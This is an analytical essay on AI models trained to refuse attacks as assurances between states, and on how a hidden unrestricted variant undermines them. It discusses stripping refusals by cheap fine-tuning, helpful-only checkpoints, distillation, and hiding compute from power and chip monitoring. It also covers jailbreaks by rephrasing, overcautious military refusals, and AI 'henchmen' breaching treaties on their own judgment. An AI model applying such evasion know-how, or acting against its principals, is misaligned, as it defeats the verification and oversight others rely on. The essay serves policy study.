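# Restricted AI Models as Promises Between States, and the Problem of a Second, Unrestricted Model

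## What a restricted model promises, and how a second model defeats it

A disposition-based assurance is a promise by a state that rests on how it has trained its AI systems to behave. Besides pledging to leave a neighbour alone, the state deploys AI that refuses to take part in an attack on that neighbour, and invites the neighbour to verify that it does. The idea comes from a discussion of how a country far ahead in AI could reassure the others before fear drives one of them to strike first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features built into AI chips, uses the term "sovereignty guarantees" for promises that let the leader keep most of the benefits of AI while removing the threat to everyone else. One of its examples is a drone controlled by a language model that has been verifiably trained to refuse offensive missions.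 The study ranks this among its most speculative ideas.

Suppose state A leads the world in AI, and state B has the engineers and money to build a frontier model, one close to the best in existence. A would much rather B didn't build one, so they agree that B will give up frontier AI and A will deploy a model that refuses to attack B's systems, whoever gives the order. Before signing, B's engineers spend two months testing the model. They ask it to map the control network of B's power grid, then ask again in B's own language, posing as a security tester with a permit, and posing as A's head of state. They also split an attack into forty steps that each look harmless. A fixes the few failures they find. The engineers report that they cannot get the model to attack, and B signs and closes its own programme. Throughout this time, a command in A's armed forces has been running another version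 of the model that was never trained to refuse anything to do with B.

The engineers' report was accurate, but it covered only the restricted model, which has the promised refusals and which A shows to other states. B also needed to know about an unrestricted variant, a model of similar ability without those refusals. A may have derived this variant from the restricted model or trained it separately.

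### How one training run yields many models

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the networks behind today's AI pass information through layers of simple processing nodes, and each weight is the strength of a connection between nodes. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. Anyone who holds the final weights can copy the model, run it and continue training it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

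Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, including much of what an attack on a power grid would require, but no settled habit of declining requests. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using less computation and more human labour. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it doesn't. To build the promise to B, A's trainers would give the model thousands of requests to attack B, rewarding each refusal and penalising each answer that helped. This changes the weights until the model usually refuses, but the knowledge of power grids it gained in pre-training remains.

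A could in principle promise to leave the ability out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, treats that as a separate kind of guarantee. It is hard to meet, because dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, and a developer would have to suppress them deliberately. A presumably also wants a model that understands attacks, if only to defend its own networks. So A's promise covers what the model is disposed to do, and the model still has the skill.

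Because weights are a file, one training run can produce many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes several from a single run. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was released to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and hacking, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic also saves "snapshots" of the model, generally called checkpoints, during training. A "helpful-only" version has no safeguards, and Anthropic used it, among other things, to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign. This version is awkward for B because a careful developer has a good reason to make one, which is to see what the model can do without restrictions. If B demanded that A never make one, B would be asking A to give up a useful safety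 test.

Some of the restriction may lie outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes combining refusals from post-training with separate classifiers, programs that watch for abuse across the whole system. If A built its product that way, B's engineers would have tested the combination, and A could switch off the classifiers without changing the weights.

### From a pledge to a built-in refusal

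States have long promised not to use a weapon against countries that give it up. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries renounced nuclear weapons while five kept them, and those that had renounced them asked for a formal assurance that nobody would use such weapons against them. Pugwash (2018), an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, explains that these security assurances are called "negative" because they oblige a state to refrain from something, whereas other assurances oblige it to come to a victim's aid. The bargain between A and B has the same structure, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an institution for advanced AI modelled on the treaty.

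The wording of the nuclear promises shows how much freedom to act a state can keep when it makes a pledge. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints them. In April 1995 the United States, Russia, Britain and France issued nearly identical statements. Each promised not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the treaty unless that member, acting together with a nuclear power, invaded or otherwise attacked the promising state, its forces or its allies. Britain added that the assurance would not apply to a country in material breach of its own non-proliferation obligations. Only China attached no such exceptions, and it also promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

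These were unilateral statements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances* recounts that the Security Council took note of them in a resolution. Decades of talks have not produced a binding version. A government can also change what it has declared. In 2018 the United States reserved the right to amend its assurance if non-nuclear strategic technologies, including cyber capabilities, developed far enough to warrant it. The next review, in 2022, dropped that reservation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*. A state may also break its word. According to a United Nations record, one delegate at the treaty's tenth review conference accused Russia of doing so by invading Ukraine, which had received Russian assurances in the Budapest Memorandum when it gave up the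 Soviet warheads on its soil.

None of this changed the weapons. A missile can still reach B after its owner has promised not to fire it there, which is why a refusal built into the AI looks like an improvement. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", statements that require no sacrifice and so prove little about intentions. A trained refusal, if it works, applies even when the model's operator, here the government that made the promise, asks the model to break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article about AI agents that decline to breach a chosen treaty, describes such a commitment as self-executing, meaning it would hold without anyone having to assume continued good faith. It might also need less intrusive inspection. B's engineers can also test the model by running it through roughly ten thousand simulated crises and counting how often it breaks the promise,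 which nobody can do with a head of state.

The comparison makes the AI version look slightly better than it is, because somebody still has to decide what counts as an attack. The four conditional nuclear assurances needed a long exception clause, and a refusal would need one too. The hardware study discusses a strike on weapons inside an adversary's territory, which a government under threat may well call defensive. A would have to decide how to treat such cases during training, and B would have to agree with those decisions.

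### The three claims inside the assurance

B's confidence rests on three claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. The declared model, the one A has shown to B, refuses as promised.
2. It is the model A uses wherever force could be used.
3. No capable unrestricted variant exists, or could be ready soon.

B's engineers spent their two months on claim 1, which is already hard to establish. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. A's own officers would be the ones trying to get round the refusal, and they would have the weights and unlimited attempts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation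 somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models, and a military command can produce as many official-looking authorisations as it likes. Still, B can examine the model that claim 1 describes, so more and better testing gives B more confidence, though never certainty.

Claim 2 concerns the places that use the model. The restricted model might draft letters in A's foreign ministry while the air force runs a different one. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies this loophole, in which a state uses another government department's AI agents to carry out the forbidden action. Military versions of commercial models already exist, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama, so a separate model for the armed forces would not be unusual. To check claim 2, B would need to see what runs in command posts, drones and cyber units, which are probably the places A would be least willing to open to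 foreigners.

Even if B could confirm that the model refuses and that every machine in A's armed forces runs it today, A could still have an unrestricted copy on a disk in a safe, unused until a crisis. This is why claim 3 includes the words "could be ready soon". Arms control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to get a forbidden capability working after deciding to break its promise. With such a copy, A's breakout time is about as long as it takes to load the file and connect it to whatever the restricted model was controlling.

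Claim 3 makes claim 2 nearly superfluous, because if A has no unrestricted variant, it has little else to run. But A could still run older and weaker software, which is less capable than the restricted model and so doesn't count as a variant of it, yet may be good enough to steer a drone into B's territory. Claim 2 also matters more the less sure B is of claim 3, because if B can't rule out a hidden variant, it can at least try to keep one away from the weapons.

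Claim 3 covers everything A has, so a single unrestricted model file would make it false, whether it is on a contractor's server, at an intelligence service, or on rented machines abroad. B's tests cannot rule this out because they examine only the model B is given. Patell and Guest raise the same problem. They write that rivals would have to believe there are no highly capable systems beyond the ones they know about, and that checking this might take fairly invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the United States. The hardware study expects a census of AI chips to reach very high coverage fairly easily, but finds it "practically quite difficult" to prove that no secret government data centres exist, partly because governments may be able to pressure companies to falsify their records.

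*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may never be able to trust that others have no hidden projects. It suggests that tracking all AI chips from now on would make a secret data centre much less likely. A chip register started today could provide good evidence about future training runs, but almost none about a file that A copied last year.

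### Four places a second model could come from

The simplest source of a second model is a checkpoint that A saved before training the model to refuse. It needs no new training and hardly any equipment until someone runs it. A very early checkpoint may be weaker, since developers now get a growing share of a model's ability from post-training, but A can train the skills first and save a copy before training the refusals. Saving the copy might leave a trace in the training logs, either an entry or a gap where an entry should be.

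A second model could also be a retrained copy of the restricted one. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the methods developers often use to instil refusals. The hardware study estimates that even the relatively small amount of computing available from consumer graphics chips would be enough to fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, and to run it. According to the study, the risk from rogue groups limited to such chips is reduced because they would be unlikely to get a powerful model's weights. But A trained the model and has had the weights all along. The only evidence of retraining might be a short burst of work on a few machines and the memories of the people who did it. Verification proposals mostly aim to detect much larger activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets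 out six layers of checks for activity that uses thousands of AI chips over several months, and deliberately excludes smaller jobs.

A could instead train an unrestricted model from scratch in a separate run. Developing a leading system this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would also leave the largest traces of the four options, because it needs a data centre with chips and a power supply, and staff who know what they are working on. But a run inside a site that B already knows about could be hard to spot from the outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator who disguises the load can do extra work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity without a power meter detecting it. Distillation is a cheaper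 method, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples, so A could pass on some of its restricted model's skill without the refusals. The work would be closer in scale to retraining than to a full training run.

Finally, A could keep a promise about its own training and still obtain a model from elsewhere, by buying it, stealing it, borrowing it from an ally or downloading it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts these models only several months behind the best proprietary systems and notes that anyone who downloads one can alter it freely. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model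 from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February. A purchase or theft might leave evidence, such as a contract or a suspicious data transfer, but A's download would look like anyone else's.

Of these routes, B has the best chance of noticing a separate training run. But A needs that route least, because the restricted model it built to reassure B already contains nearly everything an unrestricted variant requires.

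## Two proposals that rely on an AI's disposition: treaty-following AI and demonstrated restraint

Two papers explain in some detail how a state could make a promise like A's. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi treat it as a problem of international law. In their scheme, two states write a treaty, and their AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little further instruction, refuse to breach it. Patell and Guest approach the problem from the study of war, and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone even if AI made it far stronger than they are. All four writers recognise that a hidden second model would defeat the promise, but neither paper has a finished method for ruling one out.

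### From obeying the law to obeying a treaty

The treaty proposal adapts an idea about domestic law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to match human experts at computer work, and warn that these agents will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. They want agents to stay loyal to whoever employs them but refuse to break the law on that person's behalf.

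The argument is strongest for agents that work for governments. As O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, punishment after the event is a weak check on officials, who may have legal immunity or hope for a pardon. Human officials still worry about prison and their reputations, and most have a conscience. An AI agent that simply does what its government wants has none of these reasons to hold back by default, so the restraint has to come from its design. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any official power.

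*Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on the same idea, gives states another reason to care. A state acts only through its agents, so a government will struggle to find anyone to sign an agreement if it can't show that its agents will carry it out. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI "henchmen", loyal to their government and bound by nothing else. A henchman might break a treaty without orders because it judges that its government would benefit. Foreigners who discover the damage can't tell whether anyone ordered it and will probably assume that someone did, so even a government that means to keep its word would have trouble proving it.

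The proposed remedy is an agent that generally follows its government's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. In the simplest version, the agent checks itself by writing out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose A's treaty with B forbids interference with B's air-defence network, and one of A's officers tells an agent to keep B's radar operators busy during a naval exercise. The agent first checks the order for possible treaty problems and notes that the obvious plan is to flood the network with false signals. It then finds the clause on interference and considers what it could mean. If the text is unclear, the agent may consult other rules of international law, or rulings by a tribunal attached to the treaty, and rank the possible readings. It then estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty. If that risk is higher than the treaty accepts,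 the agent refuses and may suggest another way to do the job. Since a full analysis of every action would use too much computing, the agent could save it for doubtful cases.

This can go wrong in several ways. The reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produces its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* reports experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law and gave plausible answers, but had not used the method they described. One technical gap listed in *Mind The Gap* (2026) is the assumption that an AI can "reflect" on a legal question and reach a decision. Training that rewards answers people like may also bias an agent towards interpretations that suit its government. Governments may well want some of that bias, since they expect it from their own lawyers.

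Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a practical way around the first of these problems. The two states could test each other's agents on hard cases until both accept the answers, so B wouldn't have to understand how the agent reasons. Maas and Olasunkanmi think today's agents are still too brittle for this, and are writing about more capable ones that they expect fairly soon. All of these difficulties concern claim 1, which B can at least test.

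### Which agents the treaty covers

A treaty also has to specify which agents must follow it. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider covering only the agents that a state uses in certain fields, all of the state's agents, or every agent operating from its territory, including private ones. They use the narrowest scope in their analysis, partly because the wider ones raise further legal questions about private companies, even though it would let a state get around the treaty by passing forbidden work to another department.

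The article also suggests that a treaty could address a different loophole by naming the agents it covers, either as registered families of models or as particular registered copies. International treaties bind states, and a private company has no direct duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only under the domestic laws that implement it. A clever agent might argue that a treaty likewise doesn't apply to it. Naming the agent in the text makes that argument much harder.

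A register would also help B, because B could compare the models it finds with those on the list. But A writes the entries, and if it leaves a model off, that model won't have been trained to follow the treaty and B will have no entry to check. The two states could settle the legal question by adding a clause that covers every agent A deploys anywhere, but B would still have to find those agents.

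### How much inspection a built-in refusal saves

The main advantage the article claims for treaty-following agents is that they would need "less pervasive or intrusive human inspections" than other arrangements. This matters because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its secrets, a dilemma that has undercut arms control agreements before. If the agents enforce the treaty on their own side, inspectors can supposedly see less.

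A trained refusal is easier to check than an ordinary pledge by A not to use AI against B. To check the pledge, B would have to read orders and computer logs from inside A's headquarters to learn what A's officers ask their systems to do, and A would almost certainly refuse. To check a trained refusal, B needs access to the model and time to test it, but doesn't need the orders, since the model should decline forbidden ones whoever gives them. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report a similar argument about domestic law, that building compliance into AI systems can be an efficient substitute for monitoring when the systems are too opaque and too widespread for a regulator to watch.

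In the domestic version, a regulator usually has the backing of courts, and can order a company to hand over its other models and punish it for lying. B has only what A agrees to show and what B's spies can find. The trained refusal saves B work on claim 1, but B can rely on it only if claim 3 is also true, and A has no capable unrestricted variant in reserve.

Maas and Olasunkanmi concede much of this. They write that treaty-following agents would solve one verification problem, whether officials could order a treaty violation, but create others. A state might run unrestricted agents in hidden data centres, or use agents that nominally belong to private parties on its territory. It might also deploy a new generation of models without the old one's restrictions.

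They say a state could try to hide its data centres by renting machines abroad, converting a Bitcoin mine, disguising the site as heavy industry or building underground, but that each of these is difficult and other countries can monitor electricity use or rely on ordinary espionage. That seems right for a large operation. To run a hundred thousand unrestricted agents every day, A would need buildings and power that B might notice. But A could run a stored copy on machines it has already declared, without any extra buildings or power.

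They also suggest that treaty-following agents should connect regularly to a certified server, which could compare samples of the agents' legal judgments with those of an independent AI. This could catch a registered agent whose behaviour had drifted, but not an unrestricted variant, which would never connect.

B might not find the variant even after A used it. As the article notes, a cyberattack on infrastructure that the treaty protects doesn't prove that an AI carried it out, or show whose AI it was. B should also expect a determined opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for governments that may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

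A hidden system would also undermine an ordinary pledge, because A could send its forbidden orders to a machine B knew nothing about. With a trained refusal, B no longer needs to inspect A's orders and only has to search for other models. A may prefer this, since the location of its chips probably reveals less than its war plans do. But if B insisted on a search thorough enough to find a single model file, it would be more intrusive than the inspections of orders it replaced.

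### Restraint as a way to avoid a preventive war

Patell and Guest start with the reason such promises are worth having, which is the fear that a country with far better AI than anyone else could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way against every rival indefinitely. They think it unclear whether this is possible, but a rival that believes it is might attack before the leader gains that advantage, even at the risk of nuclear war. They call using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and by "restraint" they mean showing in advance that one wouldn't do it. They recommend that the United States consider restraint for its own sake, because a preventive war with another great power would do it extreme harm even if it won.

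Restraint reassures others only if it is a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is either impossible or costly, and Patell and Guest's methods divide in roughly the same way. A "costly signal" is an expense that changes what the state would gain by breaking its promise, or reveals what it intends. A "foreclosure guarantee" removes the forbidden option. An AI system that reliably refused to help with trampling would provide such a guarantee, which Patell and Guest call a guarantee about propensities, or dispositions.

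A modest first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The principle would not be new, since the United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers would then train their models to follow the specification, though such training is usually imperfect.

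This would be a full guarantee only if a rival believed both claim 1, about the American systems it knows of, and claim 3, about any it doesn't know of. Patell and Guest call both claims difficult to verify.

Even then the rival would not be entirely safe. A restricted model might help A's scientists with ordinary research, and A might use the results to build a weapon that contains no AI. Everything the model did would be consistent with the promise. To prevent this, A would have to make its models refuse to help with a lot of useful science.

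The restricted model could also help to build a successor without the restrictions. Patell and Guest consider training each system to help build its successor only if the successor will carry the same guarantee, and Maas and Olasunkanmi raise a similar possibility. Both papers express reservations about this. Developers may need to change a model's goals to correct a dangerous mistake, and this arrangement would deliberately make that harder. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles. The arrangement also would not stop A's engineers from building the successor with some other tool.

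### Why a promise made today may not last

Patell and Guest identify two problems with any promise of restraint. The "power shift" problem is that A makes its promise while it still needs other countries, but B needs the promise to hold after A has become strong enough to ignore them. The "type shift" problem is that A's intentions may change in the meantime. They analyze both problems with a simple game.

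In the game, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal of size m. B then chooses whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B waits, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c, while an aggressive A gains V_D and a restrained A gains nothing. In this game, neither side gains or loses anything if A leaves the advantage unused.

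Suppose first that A loses m only if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest call this "tying hands", and the usual example is a loss of reputation. An aggressive A will keep its word only if m is at least as large as V_D. The power shift makes it very hard to make m that large. The gain from dominating everyone may be enormous, and a dominant country has less reason to care what others think of it. Large sums of money may also stop mattering if AI has made A vastly richer.

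Paying in advance to reassure B works even less well. An aggressive A has more to gain than a restrained A from avoiding a preventive war, because peace now gives it the chance to dominate later. In the game, an aggressive A will therefore pay any up-front cost that a restrained A would pay, so B learns nothing from seeing A pay.

Training a model to refuse takes some effort up front, but not much for a country that can build frontier AI, so B shouldn't conclude much from the fact that A has done it. The unrestricted variant makes the problem worse because it also makes the promise easier to break. A already has a copy in storage, so it doesn't need to retrain a model, and its reputation doesn't suffer until somebody finds out.

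One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas avoids the need to find a second model. A could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if A attacked anyone. The penalty would apply whichever model A had used in the attack. But the chips would have to be valuable enough to deter a country on the verge of dominance, and such a country might be able to take them back by force.

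The type shift problem remains even if B is sure that A's present government is sincere. Elections and coups bring in new leaders, and current leaders may change their minds as A nears dominance. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. B's expected loss is p × V_B if it waits and c if it fights, so it should wait only if p is no greater than c/V_B.

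Here a trained refusal has an advantage over a leader's word. The weights stay the same when the government changes, so a model that refused under the old president will refuse under the new one. The advantage to B is limited, though, because the new president also inherits the engineers, the chips and any unrestricted copy that the previous government kept for safety testing.

### What a promise is worth if A can evade it

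Patell and Guest still think a sovereignty clause in a model specification would signal something, even if American officials could get around it fairly easily. Their analysis of up-front costs suggests that B should infer little from the training alone. The procedures around it may be more informative. A could require an audit whenever someone removes the guarantees, give very few people access to models without them, and change its specification only through a public process. A government that broke its promise would then have to violate these rules or visibly rewrite them. Patell and Guest expect the resulting costs to be small but not zero.

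The restriction also binds officials who have no other model to use. A colonel who wants to provoke B, and whose agents refuse, has to persuade somebody with access to the weights or to an unrestricted copy. That person may object or talk to a journalist. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people asked humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied far more often. An armed force that replaces its staff with obedient agents loses many of the people who might have refused, and the restricted model restores some of that resistance.

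How long this lasts depends partly on how often the model refuses requests it should accept. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an overcautious autonomous weapon system might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who depend on it. After a few such incidents, officers would have a legitimate reason to ask for the unrestricted version, and more and more of them would probably get it.

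Finally, the restriction can delay a reversal. If A has kept no other copy, a new government must retrain the model or build another before it can act. Since retraining takes little compute, the delay may be short, and B gains from it only if B notices what is happening. But B may not need a permanent guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect to catch up, and would then need the promise to last only until it did. A few years of restraint would help such a rival a lot, but a week's delay while A retrains the model would add very little.

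Whether these benefits are enough depends on how frightened B already was. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample its rivals. B can estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the three to get its overall chance of being trampled. It can then compare that chance with c/V_B as before.

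Suppose B counts being trampled as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 20, so it will wait as long as the chance of being trampled is no more than 20 per cent. B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that A would then get one, and an 80 per cent chance that A would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance of being trampled, so B attacks. If A's restricted model, with its audits and public rules, lowers the last figure to 60 per cent, the chance of being trampled falls to 18 per cent. B then waits, even though it still thinks A would probably abuse its power and can't rule out a second model.

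If B were certain that the advantage is possible and that A will get it, the same promise would not persuade B to wait. It would lower the chance of being trampled from 80 per cent to 60, but B would wait only if the chance were 20 per cent or less. A promise that A can evade is therefore more useful with a rival that is already close to waiting than with one that is convinced it is about to lose everything.

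Tests by B's engineers aren't enough to justify lowering the figure, since an aggressive A would also have built a model that passes them. If B later discovered that A had lied about having an unrestricted copy, it might raise the last figure to 90 per cent. In the first example, that would bring the total to 27 per cent, higher than before A made any promise.

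## Military versions of commercial models in the United States

American AI companies make separate versions of their models for the armed forces and have announced several in press releases. As far as outsiders know, none of these versions is covered by a promise to another country, so making them did not break one. But a state in B's position should expect a leading AI power to hold several versions of its best models for everyday reasons, and the American examples give some idea of what those versions are like. They have also led to a long public fight over who decides what a military model will refuse.

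### Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that only people working in classified environments can use. The company says the models "refuse less" when handling classified information and went through the same safety testing as its other models. It also says they are better with intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages these agencies need.

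The case for a military version is largely practical. An ordinary chatbot may mistake a page marked "secret" for a leak and refuse to discuss it, which would make it useless to an analyst who works with classified documents. Other agencies have had similar trouble. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

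The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes that episode and how Claude Gov differs from the commercial product. Anthropic trains commercial Claude to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

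The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it. If B had compiled a list of American models from press releases, the list would have been missing Claude Gov for those three months, even though nobody had set out to deceive B.

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon launched two more military versions, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, on its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, MeriTalk reported. The platform had opened the previous December with a government version of Google's Gemini, and 1.7 million people had used it. Both new versions can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. In its announcements, the Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and suggests using Grok for market research and supply chains. Neither announcement mentions refusals.

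The clearest documented difference from the public ChatGPT is how the military version handles data. Fortune (2026) reports that it keeps users' data inside its own environment and doesn't use it for training. Work on a version for controlled information began in February, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and much of the next six months was presumably spent on security rather than on changing the model's behaviour. A military version may therefore be much the same model on a more secure server, and B couldn't tell from the name whether the developer had removed any refusals.

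### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (8 September 2026) reports on documents that the news organisation obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One of them expands a deal worth up to $200 million that OpenAI and the Pentagon had made the previous summer. Among other things, it requires OpenAI to deliver work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon wanted these models to accept.

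OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording is in their contract. OpenAI's spokesperson said the wording appeared to come from an earlier draft by the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

Some evidence casts doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked "draft". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI accepted some version of the expanded contract that day. When asked, the government's lawyer told the reporters that the document with the clause was final. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer, and some days after that said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the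 correct version but gave no date. A later contract, signed on 27 February for work on classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

The denials may still be true, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file. Either way, OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for such models, but outsiders cannot establish whether it got them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". But "minimal" could also mean as few refusals as OpenAI considered safe.

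In February, OpenAI had described its arrangements differently. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) denies that the company is supplying models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. OpenAI wrote that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of the safeguards, and that its own security-cleared engineers would be involved. It also claimed that other laboratories had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

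Even well-informed Americans have trouble checking such statements. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the contract contained that provision. If Carson and a news organisation with a lawsuit can't establish what the Pentagon has bought, B is unlikely to do so from abroad.

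### Versions without refusals, kept for testing

Developers also keep models that refuse almost nothing, such as the helpful-only version described in Anthropic's system card. They can use these models to find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous task is capable of doing it.

Outside testers have the same need. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they would do as well against a real company. But the institute ran the tests with the safeguards off, which means a government body outside the United States was able to use a very capable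 American hacking system without its normal restrictions.

Leading developers also have stronger models than any they have released. Anthropic briefed senior American officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. By April 2026, according to news reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. If B had tested only the models sold to the public at the time, it would have missed one of the most capable American models.

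### Fewer refusals, wider permission and no restrictions

A model that refuses less, a contract that permits every lawful use, and a model with no restrictions are three different things. Suppose one of A's officers gives a model a classified report on B's air defences and asks for a summary, then for a plan to disable them. A commercial model might decline both requests. A model like Claude Gov, which is trained to work with classified documents, would probably write the summary, and might or might not write the plan. If A's contract with the developer allowed all lawful uses, the officer would be entitled to ask for the plan, but the model could still refuse, because the contract wouldn't change its weights. A helpful-only model would most likely produce both the summary and the plan, even if the contract forbade the officer to ask for them.

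B cares mainly about the plan. A developer could make a model more willing to summarise secret documents while keeping its refusal to help attack B. A military version is therefore not necessarily unrestricted, and B would have to test it to find out.

B can learn much less from the contract terms. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reports that both Google and OpenAI have agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI lists some limits in its contract, including one on autonomous weapons, but that limit applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. But A's lawyers would decide whether an attack on B was lawful, and B would be unwise to rely on their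 judgment.

### Who controls the restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its limits on Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

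On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

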